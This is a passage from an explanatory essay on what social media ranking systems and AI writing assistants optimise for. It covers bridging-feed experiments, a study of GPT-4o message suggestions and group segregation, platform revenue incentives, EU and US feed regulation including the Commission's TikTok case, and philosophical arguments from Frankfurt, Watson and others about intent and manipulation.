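| Preference for conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No significant change |
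| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant change | No significant change |

The researchers compared the first 100 posts that some participants saw in each feed. Posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists made up about 22% of the chronological feed and 27% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed also had more conservative posts and, by a smaller margin, more liberal posts.

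People who switched the algorithm on were also more likely to start following conservative activists. When someone switches it off, the accounts she followed because of it stay in her chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching it on changed people's views while switching it off didn't. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently to political posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.

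Their explanation may help us understand why some earlier experiments detected no effect on political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In some, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. These changes substantially altered what people saw. But if Facebook's ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed, switching it off for a few months would not undo that influence.

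Lasting follows don't explain why Meta's experiments found no effect on affective polarization, though, since Gauthier and colleagues found none even when they switched X's algorithm on. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which reports a later experiment from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that the Meta studies most likely tested the wrong changes. A newest-first feed still contains any hostile posts that people's friends have just written. Like nearly all such experiments, the Meta studies also changed only participants' feeds, so other users had no new reason to write differently.

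Ranking by engagement may have only a small effect on how people feel about the other side. There is better evidence that it shows people more hostile and political posts.

### Ranking for approval across divides

Instead of removing hostile posts, a platform can use *bridging*, which means favouring content that people on opposed sides both value. Suppose a network has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and let $p_D$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that a member of each party approves of a post. A simple engagement score averages the two, while a simple bridging score takes the lower one:

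$$\text{engagement} = \frac{p_D + p_R}{2} \qquad \text{bridging} = \min(p_D,\, p_R)$$

If 40% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans approve of Post C, it scores 21% for engagement and 2% for bridging. If 18% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans approve of Post D, it scores 16.5% for engagement and 15% for bridging. Post C therefore ranks above Post D for engagement but below it for bridging.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such ideas. A browser extension changed the feeds of people using Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 people in the analysis, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking. The researchers randomly assigned the others to five alternatives, three of which they chose through a competition.

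| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, outrage and similar posts | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
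| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Stray and colleagues had preregistered ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three: polarization, time on the platforms and people's experience of them. They detected no effect on support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

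People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed. They argue from the result for X that a platform can't assume its current ranking is the best available compromise between its business and society.

Stray and colleagues present the results as evidence for bridging, which describes them only loosely. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the definition of bridging, had no significant effect on polarization and reduced time on X. The ranking with the largest estimated effect only added news. The experiment was too small to show that any of the five rankings worked better than the others, so it better supports the conclusion that changing a feed in one of several ways can reduce polarization slightly.

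The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because they couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users might also share less polarizing material, and publishers might write calmer posts if those reached more people. This would be the loop from the start of the section in reverse. The reasoning is plausible, but an experiment on individual users can't test it.

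### When a tool serves each person separately

A writing assistant can affect the groups people form by changing their messages, whereas a ranking system chooses among messages already written. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied what happens when an assistant serves each person separately.

Groups can become segregated even when nobody wants that. Suppose one chat room has three people who favour a policy and one who opposes it, and a second room has the reverse. Everyone would be happy in an evenly split room, but nobody wants to argue alone. Each lone dissenter moves to the other room to find allies, and now everyone in each room agrees. A tool that helped the two dissenters find comfortable rooms would have served their intentions while helping to segregate the groups.

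In the experiment, 711 people discussed a controversial topic in online groups that began with three or four members. They talked for four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each one. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages as they typed. "Individual" assistance used only the participant's own position, while "relational" assistance also used the other group members' positions to look for common ground.

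Huq and colleagues measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. A value of 1 means people shared groups only with those who agreed with them, and 0 means opinion made no difference to who talked to whom. They also measured how far apart the groups' opinions were.

| | No assistant | Individual | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that came from the assistant | None | 45.1% | 37.0% |
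| Segregation | Little change | Little change | Fell by 0.135 |
| Growth per round in the distance between groups | 0.108 | 0.292 | 0.048 (not significantly different from no assistant) |

Individual assistance left the overall correlation about the same but increased the differences between groups. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their opinion, so these differences came mainly from people choosing different groups.

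Relational assistance made conversations more positive, and groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed afterwards. In later sessions, participants saw an on-screen instruction to acknowledge others' points and find common ground instead of suggested messages. They wrote slightly more positively than participants without help, but segregation didn't fall. People apparently needed the suggested sentences themselves, and when they used one, they sent it unchanged 96.3% of the time.

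The individual assistant was a harsh version of an intent objective. Huq and colleagues told it to reinforce each person's stance "even if it is divisive" and to be firm instead of seeking compromise. Participants hadn't asked for that. They had only marked their position on a seven-point scale, and someone strongly in favour of a policy may still want a friendly conversation about it. The study shows that an assistant can push groups apart when it treats a person's opinion as her whole intent, but not what would happen if it asked her what she wanted from the discussion.

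The participants were also strangers who could leave a group without losing anything. The sister can't join another family, so if an assistant sharpened everyone's messages, her relatives might stay in the group and stop replying.

### Whose aim a bridging system serves

Relational assistance can still serve a user's intent. Huq and colleagues describe it as helping people say what they want "to the people I am talking to", and their assistant was meant to stay consistent with each participant's view. The sister probably wants her brother to listen, so a tool that considers how he will take her message may help her.

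A bridging objective rewards a post for appealing to both sides, whether or not its writer or reader cares about that. A campaigner may want to rally her supporters, and a reader may want news only from people he trusts. A bridging feed could hide her post from him even though both wanted him to see it.

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people's reported experience of the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. Two rankings accounted for most of this, Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) and Add News (−0.068), although Add News also had the largest estimated reduction in polarization. The researchers suggest that the news may have been depressing or may have replaced posts people valued.

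Asking people what they think of their feed may not reveal such a conflict. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* asked 1,000 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, for their opinions on six topics before and after they read three short posts. When participants saw posts approved by their own political side, their beliefs became more polarized and less accurate than with any other ranking tested, yet they rated these posts as more insightful. A bridging ranking increased agreement between the two sides in some cases, while a ranking designed to improve the group's accuracy made factual judgements more accurate. Reading three posts is very different from using a real feed, but the result fits the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, in which a feed built from users' own ratings was less hostile overall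 but showed them fewer tweets from the other side.

A platform therefore has to defend the social aim of bridging, including the choice of which divisions to bridge. It can't justify bridging by claiming that it gives users what they want. Agreement isn't always a good sign, either. Huq and colleagues warn that tools that promote receptiveness may oversimplify disagreements or favour one group's idea of civility, and that keeping people in conversation can expose them to harassment.

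Users can also choose bridging for themselves. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building software that will offer bridging feeds to people on Bluesky and related apps. Bridging becomes part of a subscriber's intent. But the people who write the most hostile posts are probably among the least likely to subscribe, and they would keep writing for everyone else.

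## What following intent costs a platform, and what the law requires

Unlike the researchers building bridging feeds for Bluesky, a company funded by advertising needs its feeds to make money. Before it stops optimising for attention, it will want to know how many users, and how much of their time, it would lose.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected much of the public evidence on this in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They held a one-day workshop for 18 people, including staff of seven large platforms, then looked for published figures or leaked documents on each point discussed. Some of their claims still rest on company experiments that no outsider has seen. Four of the ten authors worked for LinkedIn or Pinterest, and the authors say they believe platforms could make much more use of signals other than engagement.

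### Time spent now and users kept later

People use a platform less when it gives up personalised ranking altogether. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and their time on the site fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In similar experiments in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

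These tests compare a complete ranking system with almost no ranking. The normal feeds were ranked on many factors besides predicted engagement, and a feed built from users' stated wishes would be ranked too. So the losses show that ranking is valuable to a platform, but not that the platform has to rank for attention.

Time spent is also different from *retention*, which is whether people keep choosing to come back. A platform might measure retention by counting how many people open the app each day. Suppose a company is choosing between two feeds, and Feed A keeps people on the app a little longer than Feed B, but more of them quit the app each month.

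| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day for each remaining user | 40 | 38 |
| Users who leave each month | 2% | 1% |
| Minutes a day per original user, at the start | 40 | 38 |
| After six months | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| After two years | 24.6 | 29.9 |

Feed B overtakes Feed A after about five months and needs about a year to make up the minutes it lost at the beginning. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, when Feed A still looks better.

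When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos for some users, their watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than that of users who still had the old ranking. Facebook ran the reverse experiment. For a random group of users, it removed some of the ranking terms that penalised low-quality posts, mainly clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

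Long experiments can harm the people in them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about a control group of roughly 10% of users. TikTok withheld from this group changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

A company that aimed for retention instead of time spent would probably treat its users better, but it still wouldn't be following their intent. The sister may open the app every day only because her family posts nowhere else. The quality scores in these experiments are the same for every viewer, so they can count against a video that a particular person badly wants to see.

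The workshop participants thought that active engagement, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, was more valuable for retention than passive engagement. This is encouraging, since people usually bookmark and follow on purpose. But they also counted long comments as active engagement, which would include a furious three-paragraph reply.

### Whether surveys and controls pay for themselves

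Cunningham and colleagues write in their summary that platforms can increase retention further by asking people which posts they want to see, but their detailed evidence is weaker. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other survey questions didn't work, and the researchers knew of no clear public evidence on the point. A correlation also doesn't show that ranking by the answers would make more people stay.

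Five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys. At one, the predicted answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Wording also matters, because people give nearly everything four or five out of five. "Worth your time" was so easy a standard to meet that it barely separated good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

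Newer evidence on cost is mixed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, feeds that weren't designed for engagement slightly reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. Platforms may therefore be able to afford an intent objective, but no published experiment has shown that it earns a large platform as much as it costs.

Few people use the controls that platforms already provide. At most of the companies in the workshop, only a few per cent of users used controls other than the buttons for following accounts. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026) quotes a European official as saying that 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed.

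Low use of controls doesn't necessarily mean that people are happy with what they get. In one of Meta's own experiments, 0.72% of users switched on a setting that hid the number of likes, but when Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. If the setting had simply reflected what people wanted, the two figures would have been much closer. One platform increased the use of controls up to tenfold through measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. The Compass extension similarly got more instructions from its users by asking them in the feed.

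Even rare clicks can be useful. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dismiss with the small "X" in the corner. When the company used those predictions in ranking, answers to its "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common. But people also report or dismiss posts to hurt someone they disagree with, so a platform that relies on these clicks has to guard against organised campaigns.

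### How the source of income changes what pays

Advertising can give a platform a reason to show people things they don't want, even when it knows exactly what they like. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, show this with a model in which each viewer cares about one subject. If a video has quality $q$ and the viewer's taste for quality is $v$, watching it gives her

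$$\text{benefit} = \begin{cases} vq - c & \text{if it is on her subject} \\ -c & \text{if it is on another subject, or is an advertisement} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the cost of her attention. Suppose that $vq=3$ and $c=1$, and that her subject is gardening. Five gardening videos leave her 10 better off. In a simple version of the model, the platform can add up to ten advertisements or videos on other subjects before the whole session stops being worthwhile for her.

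Besides advertisements, the platform may add a cookery video, because the cook will work harder if he gets an audience. People who like cookery then get better videos and give them more attention, which the platform can sell. Chen and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a platform maximising advertising income will show some viewers videos that aren't worth their time.

They also conclude that recommendations become more accurate when each advertisement earns more. The platform then has a stronger reason to save people's attention for advertisements, so it pays its best video makers in money instead of extra viewers. The gardener sees fewer cookery videos, but she isn't necessarily better off, because advertisements take up her time too. The researchers warn that rules which make advertising less profitable could make recommendations less accurate. These are theoretical predictions about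 a platform with no competitors.

A subscriber pays the same whether she watches for ten hours or a hundred, so extra time helps the company only if it makes her more likely to renew. The company's income therefore depends more on what she thinks of the service. But some people keep paying because they forgot to cancel or couldn't work out how. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would address this by requiring companies to let users cancel in a few steps and to get their active consent before turning a free trial into a paid plan, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

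Competition helps if the alternative is something people value on reflection. In the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues, $W$ is the value of what a user could do elsewhere. When $W$ is 1, she uses the platform even if the moreishness of its content, $p$, is as high as 0.91, and sessions can reach 20 items. If a rival service raises $W$ to 1.5, she stays away once $p$ exceeds about 0.77, and the longest possible session falls to about 13 items. A rival that is merely harder to put down doesn't raise $W$ and may push both companies towards more moreish feeds. The sister also can't move to a better network if her relatives stay on the old one.

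Companies that make chat assistants now face the same choice. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised that advertisements wouldn't influence the answers and repeated that it doesn't optimise for time spent. The following month Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertisements. OpenAI may keep its promise, but a company that sells advertising space in conversations has a reason to want more conversations that it wouldn't have if it relied on subscriptions alone.

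### What the law asks of a ranking system

The main laws on feeds limit particular ways of winning attention or let people avoid them, but none requires a platform to follow its users' intent. They mostly protect the person looking at a feed, and none requires a writing tool to keep the sender's meaning.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it asks of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 25 | In force | Not to use interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or impair free choice |
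| DSA, Article 27 | In force | To explain the main factors in its ranking and any options for changing them |
| DSA, Article 38 | In force for the largest platforms | To offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | In force for the largest platforms | To assess and reduce serious risks, including those from ranking |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal, September 2026 | Not to rank for children by engagement alone |
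| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal, November 2026 | To let people switch off addictive features |
| California's SB 976 | Law since 2024; an appeals court declined to block its feed rule in September 2025 | To get a parent's consent before giving a minor a personalised feed |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Law since 2024; takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules | Much the same as California |

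Article 27 lets the company choose what its ranking optimises. A platform that ranks only by predicted viewing time can comply by saying so in plain language.

Article 38 gives people an alternative to the personalised feed, but a Dutch case showed how easily a company can weaken it. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the personalised feed after they had chosen another one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice when they close and reopen the app, and to make the option easy to find. The judge treated the constant resetting as the kind of manipulative design that Article 25 forbids. Meta said it would appeal.

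The ruling protects one stated preference, the choice of feed, but it doesn't make the alternative feed any good. EU law defines profiling broadly, as automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's interests or behaviour. Software that ranks posts by the sister's written instructions might well count. If it does, the alternative that Article 38 guarantees is a feed that ignores both what she does and what she says she wants.

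### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has come closest to telling a company what its ranking should reward. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised ranking were addictive. It objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It wanted TikTok to phase out endless scrolling and add effective breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

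A finding on the protection of minors followed in July, and a third, on 6 November, dealt with the ranking itself. The Commission said that the more videos about sadness or body image someone watches, the more TikTok shows her, and that this can harm her even if each video is harmless alone. Investigators used internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They keep their specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

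The Commission argues that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because TikTok gives more weight to people's viewing time than to their explicit choices. TikTok doesn't publish its weights, but X's show how this could happen. Under X's August formula, 40 seconds of predicted viewing add 0.16 points to a post's score, which outweighs a 1-in-300 chance that the viewer will press "not interested".

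The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* lists the changes the Commission has in mind. TikTok would rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. An official told journalists that the case was "addressing a business model".

TikTok's main defence against repetition is software that spreads similar videos out. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) finds that TikTok didn't state in its 2025 risk report how much repetition this software allows. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it removed. But the software works on videos that break no rule, and Isola points out that removal counts therefore can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme.

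In a statement reproduced in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives people direct control over what they see. The company can still contest the evidence. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. According to Világgazdaság, this was the fifth time the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules, and the Commission had yet to impose a fine.

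The demand to put explicit choices ahead of viewing time rests on a legal duty to reduce harm, which can conflict with following the user's intent. Suppose a teenager writes that she wants as many extreme diet videos as possible. A feed that followed her instructions would create the pattern the Commission objects to, and Article 35 could require TikTok to override them. In Gabriel's terms, the duty protects her interests, and her stated preferences matter mainly because following them is safer than following her viewing time.

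### Proposed European rules

The KIDS Act would turn part of the TikTok case into a general rule. Martin reports that Commission officials said the case directly inspired the Act's ban on recommending content to children solely from engagement signals. If the word "solely" stays in the final text without further conditions, a platform could perhaps comply by giving survey responses a tiny weight in its ranking. Another provision would go further towards following users' intent by requiring platforms to offer recommender systems that minors can "control, tune and reset", according to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*.

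For adults, the Digital Fairness Act relies on an off switch. Some members of the European Parliament object that people won't find it, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Social Democrats want feeds without personalisation to be the default. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that a company that broke the Act's rules on addictive design would be acting unfairly even without proof that the design had distorted a typical consumer's decision. That would make the rules much easier to enforce.

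Meta's experiment with like counts supports the critics, since so few people changed the setting themselves. The Commission itself complained in February that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, and Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a law firm's reading of that finding, concludes that optional controls won't be enough under the DSA. But a non-personalised default would give many people a worse feed, and those who switched personalisation back on would also bring back the old objective. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on either proposal.

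### American laws and free speech

California and New York define an addictive feed broadly, as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or her device. Both make exceptions for what she has expressly asked for, such as posts from an account she follows. A child could therefore see her cousin's posts, newest first, without a parent's permission. But if she told the app that she wanted more science and fewer video games, and it stored that preference to rank posts, the feed would probably count as addictive. Because these laws restrict personalisation in general, they could apply to a feed built on intent as well as one built on attention.

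NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law under the First Amendment, arguing that arranging posts is protected expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of stories. In 2024 the US Supreme Court accepted that a platform expresses something when it applies its own standards to what it shows. The Court left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

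The appeals court that considered California's law in September 2025 declined to block the rule on feeds but blocked one that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. It said that whether a feed is protected speech depends on how its algorithm works. A company that ranks purely by predicted engagement may therefore have a weaker free-speech defence than one that applies its own view of quality. A company whose feed only carries out each user's instructions could also have a weaker defence, because the feed expresses little of the company's own judgement.

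Lawsuits over harm can make capturing attention more expensive without specifying what a platform should optimise. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the first American jury verdict to hold major social media companies liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. The jury awarded US$6 million, which is trivial for two companies worth trillions, but the decision could influence how platforms design their products. If many similar claims succeeded, an addictive feed might cost a company more than the extra advertising revenue it brings in.

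## The moral arguments for and against each objective

Whatever the law allows, what a platform ought to optimise is a moral question, and the answer may differ between a message, a feed and a call. Three cases help to compare the arguments:

- The sister has typed her furious message about the weekends, and a writing tool offers her a gentle version.
- At ten in the evening, a man who has to be up at six told a video app that he wanted to be asleep by midnight. It is now 1 a.m. and he is still watching.
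- On a first date by video, a woman has switched on a filter that broadens her smile. The man she is talking to doesn't know.

### Respecting what people do

People who defend engagement can argue that people give something up when they choose, while their stated wishes may be merely aspirational. The viewer gave up an hour of sleep to keep watching. Perhaps the hour after midnight is the only one in the day he has to himself, and he would rather be tired than lose it. Similarly, if the sister reads the gentle version and sends the furious one anyway, her choice is some evidence of what she wants.

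Even if these choices are mistakes, it may be wrong to override them. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good, and it is especially hard to justify when a company does it to millions of adults who never asked for its guidance. The philosopher Seth Lazar opposes ranking for engagement, but he accepts part of this objection. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that people who judge what is good or bad for others place themselves above those others, which undermines equality.

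These are good reasons to respect what people choose, but they don't give a platform a reason to make people choose more of it. A librarian who lends a reader any book he asks for respects his choices. If she studied which books keep him from leaving and put those on the nearest shelf, she would be trying to change his choices, and the fact that he picked the books up himself would not excuse her.

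The viewer is a harder case for defenders of engagement because he told the app to stop at midnight. If it does, nobody has substituted their judgement for his. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without going to them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The crew are following his judgement when they keep him tied up.

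A defender of engagement might ask why a man's decision at ten o'clock to lock the app should override his wish to use it at one. He may have changed his mind for a good reason, such as a message from a friend in trouble. This is a strong argument for letting him open the lock after, say, a minute's wait, but a weak one for ignoring his request to be locked out. If actions show what people want, as the defender holds, then switching on the lock is evidence of what he wants, since he gave up some freedom to watch later. The objection is more convincing if he only told a survey that he'd like to sleep more.

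### Which desires are a person's own

The viewer wants to keep watching and also wants to sleep. To side with one desire, we need a reason to think it is more truly his. The best-known attempt to supply one is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. People also have second-order desires, desires about their own desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one he acts on, Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*.

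He illustrates the idea with three drug addicts, each of whom will inevitably take the drug. The last column applies the distinction to the feed.

| Frankfurt's addict | His attitude | A similar viewer at 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win | Keeps watching and wishes he would stop |
| Wanton | Doesn't care which of his desires wins | Keeps watching and has no view about it |
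| Willing | Is delighted with his addiction and would restore it if it faded | Keeps watching and wouldn't change a thing |

The unwilling addict acts on a desire of his own, but he doesn't want that desire to move him. Frankfurt thinks the addict can therefore meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will. Under an attention objective, a platform treats unwilling, willing and wanton viewers alike if they watch for equally long. Under an intent objective, it would stop the feed for the unwilling viewer and continue it for the willing one. The wanton viewer has no second-order volition, or preference about which of his desires he acts on, so his behaviour may be the best evidence of what he wants.

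The distinction applies to the message too. Frankfurt describes people who want to be kind but act out of nastiness, without any inner struggle. If the sister is like this, the gentle version may be closer to what she wants to say, even though she typed the furious one without hesitating.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why second-order desires should have this authority. They are themselves desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. Someone might care as little about which second-order desire wins as the wanton does about his first-order ones. Frankfurt had anticipated that a person could go on forming ever-higher orders of desire, and answered that he can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson finds this arbitrary, because ending the series doesn't explain what makes that desire the person's own.

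Watson instead distinguishes what people desire from what they value. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but sees nothing good in doing it. For Watson, people's values are the principles and aims they would say define a good and defensible life when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. He adds that a strong desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts, so that she sincerely thinks an act worthwhile but later regrets it. This can happen when someone sends a message in a rage.

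Calm answers can mislead too. Watson points out that some attitudes are left over from a person's upbringing. Someone taught that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it while seeing no reason to stay married. Likewise, the sister may say she wants to be gentle because she learned as a girl to keep the peace, though on reflection she thinks her brother needs to know how angry she is. Defenders of engagement are right to distrust stated wishes here, but her behaviour wouldn't reliably show what she thinks either, since the same habit could lead her to pick the gentle version. A tool might do better to ask which version she would be willing to defend to her brother.

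A user's enthusiasm doesn't clear the platform of responsibility either. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that somebody deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Both may then be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people can each be fully responsible for turning on a light if they flick separate switches at the same moment. A company that deliberately encouraged the viewer's late-night habit can't use his present enjoyment of it as an excuse.

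### Influence that people can't see

Another argument against maximising attention is that a platform may manipulate people to get it. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide, and coercion restricts their acceptable options. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions to steer them towards the manipulator's ends, and it doesn't have to involve a false belief.

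The app seems to manipulate the viewer if it has learned that he rarely stops once a video has begun, and so starts the next one before he has time to think. Telling him that his series had two good episodes left would be persuasion, and charging him a large fee for closing the app would be coercion.

Susser and colleagues give an example from Uber. When drivers tried to log out, the app might show them a message that they were only $10 away from earning $330, an arbitrary target that exploited people's preoccupation with goals. The app also lined up the next passenger before the current trip ended.

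Drivers may lose money this way, but a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treats the harm to autonomy as deeper. Autonomy here means, roughly, people's capacity to make decisions they can recognise and endorse as their own. The viewer could therefore have a complaint even if he wakes up feeling fine.

A viewer can know that feeds compete for attention without knowing how the app is influencing him now, just as he can know that casinos want his money without knowing how a slot machine works. So a platform could still be hiding its influence, even if it answers that everyone knows about this competition.

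A platform could also say that no engineer set out to exploit tired people. This is a better reply, because a ranking model has no aims of its own. Lazar avoids this difficulty by counting some effects on whole populations as manipulation even if nobody intended them. A narrower answer is that a company becomes responsible once it knows how its model keeps people watching and leaves the model running anyway.

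The argument doesn't always favour an intent objective. The woman's smile filter does what she intends, but it covertly influences a man who can't take it into account. Anyone who objects to the feed because its influence is hidden should object to the filter too.

### When a score replaces an aim

*How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (Nguyen, 2021) focuses more on the aims of people who post. People talk to inform each other, to persuade, to make friends or to work something out together, and they often can't say exactly how well a conversation went. Twitter gives them exact counts of likes, retweets and followers.

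Nguyen compares this to a game. Players take on simple goals for an hour and then drop them, and part of the pleasure is that, unlike in ordinary life, everybody knows what counts as success. When an app adds points to an ordinary activity, people get the same pleasure only if they adopt the points as a goal. Because the activity is part of their real lives rather than a separate game, the new goal displaces the ones they already had.

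Suppose the sister learns that fury is the only way to get her brother's attention. She still wants to persuade him, but has found a nastier way to do it. Nguyen worries that the sister could lose that aim and start to care about the thirty replies instead, until a quiet post that persuaded her brother but got no reaction would feel like a failure.

One objection is that likes already combine many people's values, because everyone who likes a post has their own reasons. Nguyen replies that being guided by an audience's total approval is very different from following one's own sense of what matters. Likes also measure approval badly, because people usually press the button on first impression, so the like count doesn't reflect whether a post changes someone's mind over several weeks.

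The count also doesn't measure how much a post meant to anyone. Nguyen illustrates this with Matt Strohl's criticism of Rotten Tomatoes, a website that gives the percentage of critics who reviewed a film positively. A film that every critic finds slightly better than average scores 100%, while a film that half the critics adore and half dislike scores 50%.

Nguyen says Twitter invites users to adopt its scores, but he doesn't claim that it forces them to. A defender of engagement could say that adults are free to accept the invitation. But such an invitation can be hard to refuse. When Disney ranked its hospitality workers by speed, productivity and injuries both rose. Workers called the system the "electronic whip" and said they couldn't help being motivated by it, although they hated it.

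This is an argument against visible scores rather than against optimising for attention. A platform could rank for attention while hiding every count, and it could cause the same problem by showing people an intent score. If the writing tool showed the sister that her message was "92% assertive", she might start writing to raise the percentage.

### Whom fidelity to intent can hurt

On Frankfurt's account, the desires a person endorses need not be decent. He says in a footnote that a second-order volition need not express a moral view and may even be capricious. A man who sends his former partner threats may have thought it over calmly and be fully committed to frightening her. A tool built only to serve his intent would make the threats more frightening.

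A defender of intent can reply that the recipient is also a user, and she intends to be left alone. That is true, but the designer then has two conflicting intentions, and fidelity to intent gives no way to choose between them. Explaining why her wish outweighs the sender's requires a separate claim about harm or rights.

The date involves a milder conflict. The woman wants to seem warm, while the man wants to know whether she likes him. Most respondents in the survey by Guerouaou and colleagues thought it acceptable for a speaker to hide a voice filter's purpose from listeners, which sometimes seems right. For example, the researchers describe filters that mask a job applicant's sex, accent or ethnicity to prevent discrimination. The interviewer has no legitimate use for the information these filters remove, but the man on the date has a legitimate use for knowing whether the woman likes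 him, because he is deciding whether to see her again.

Filters can also affect people outside the conversation. Suppose that half of all people on first dates are keen to meet again. Keen people smile broadly on 60% of their dates and the others on 20%, so someone with a broad smile has a 75% chance of being keen:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

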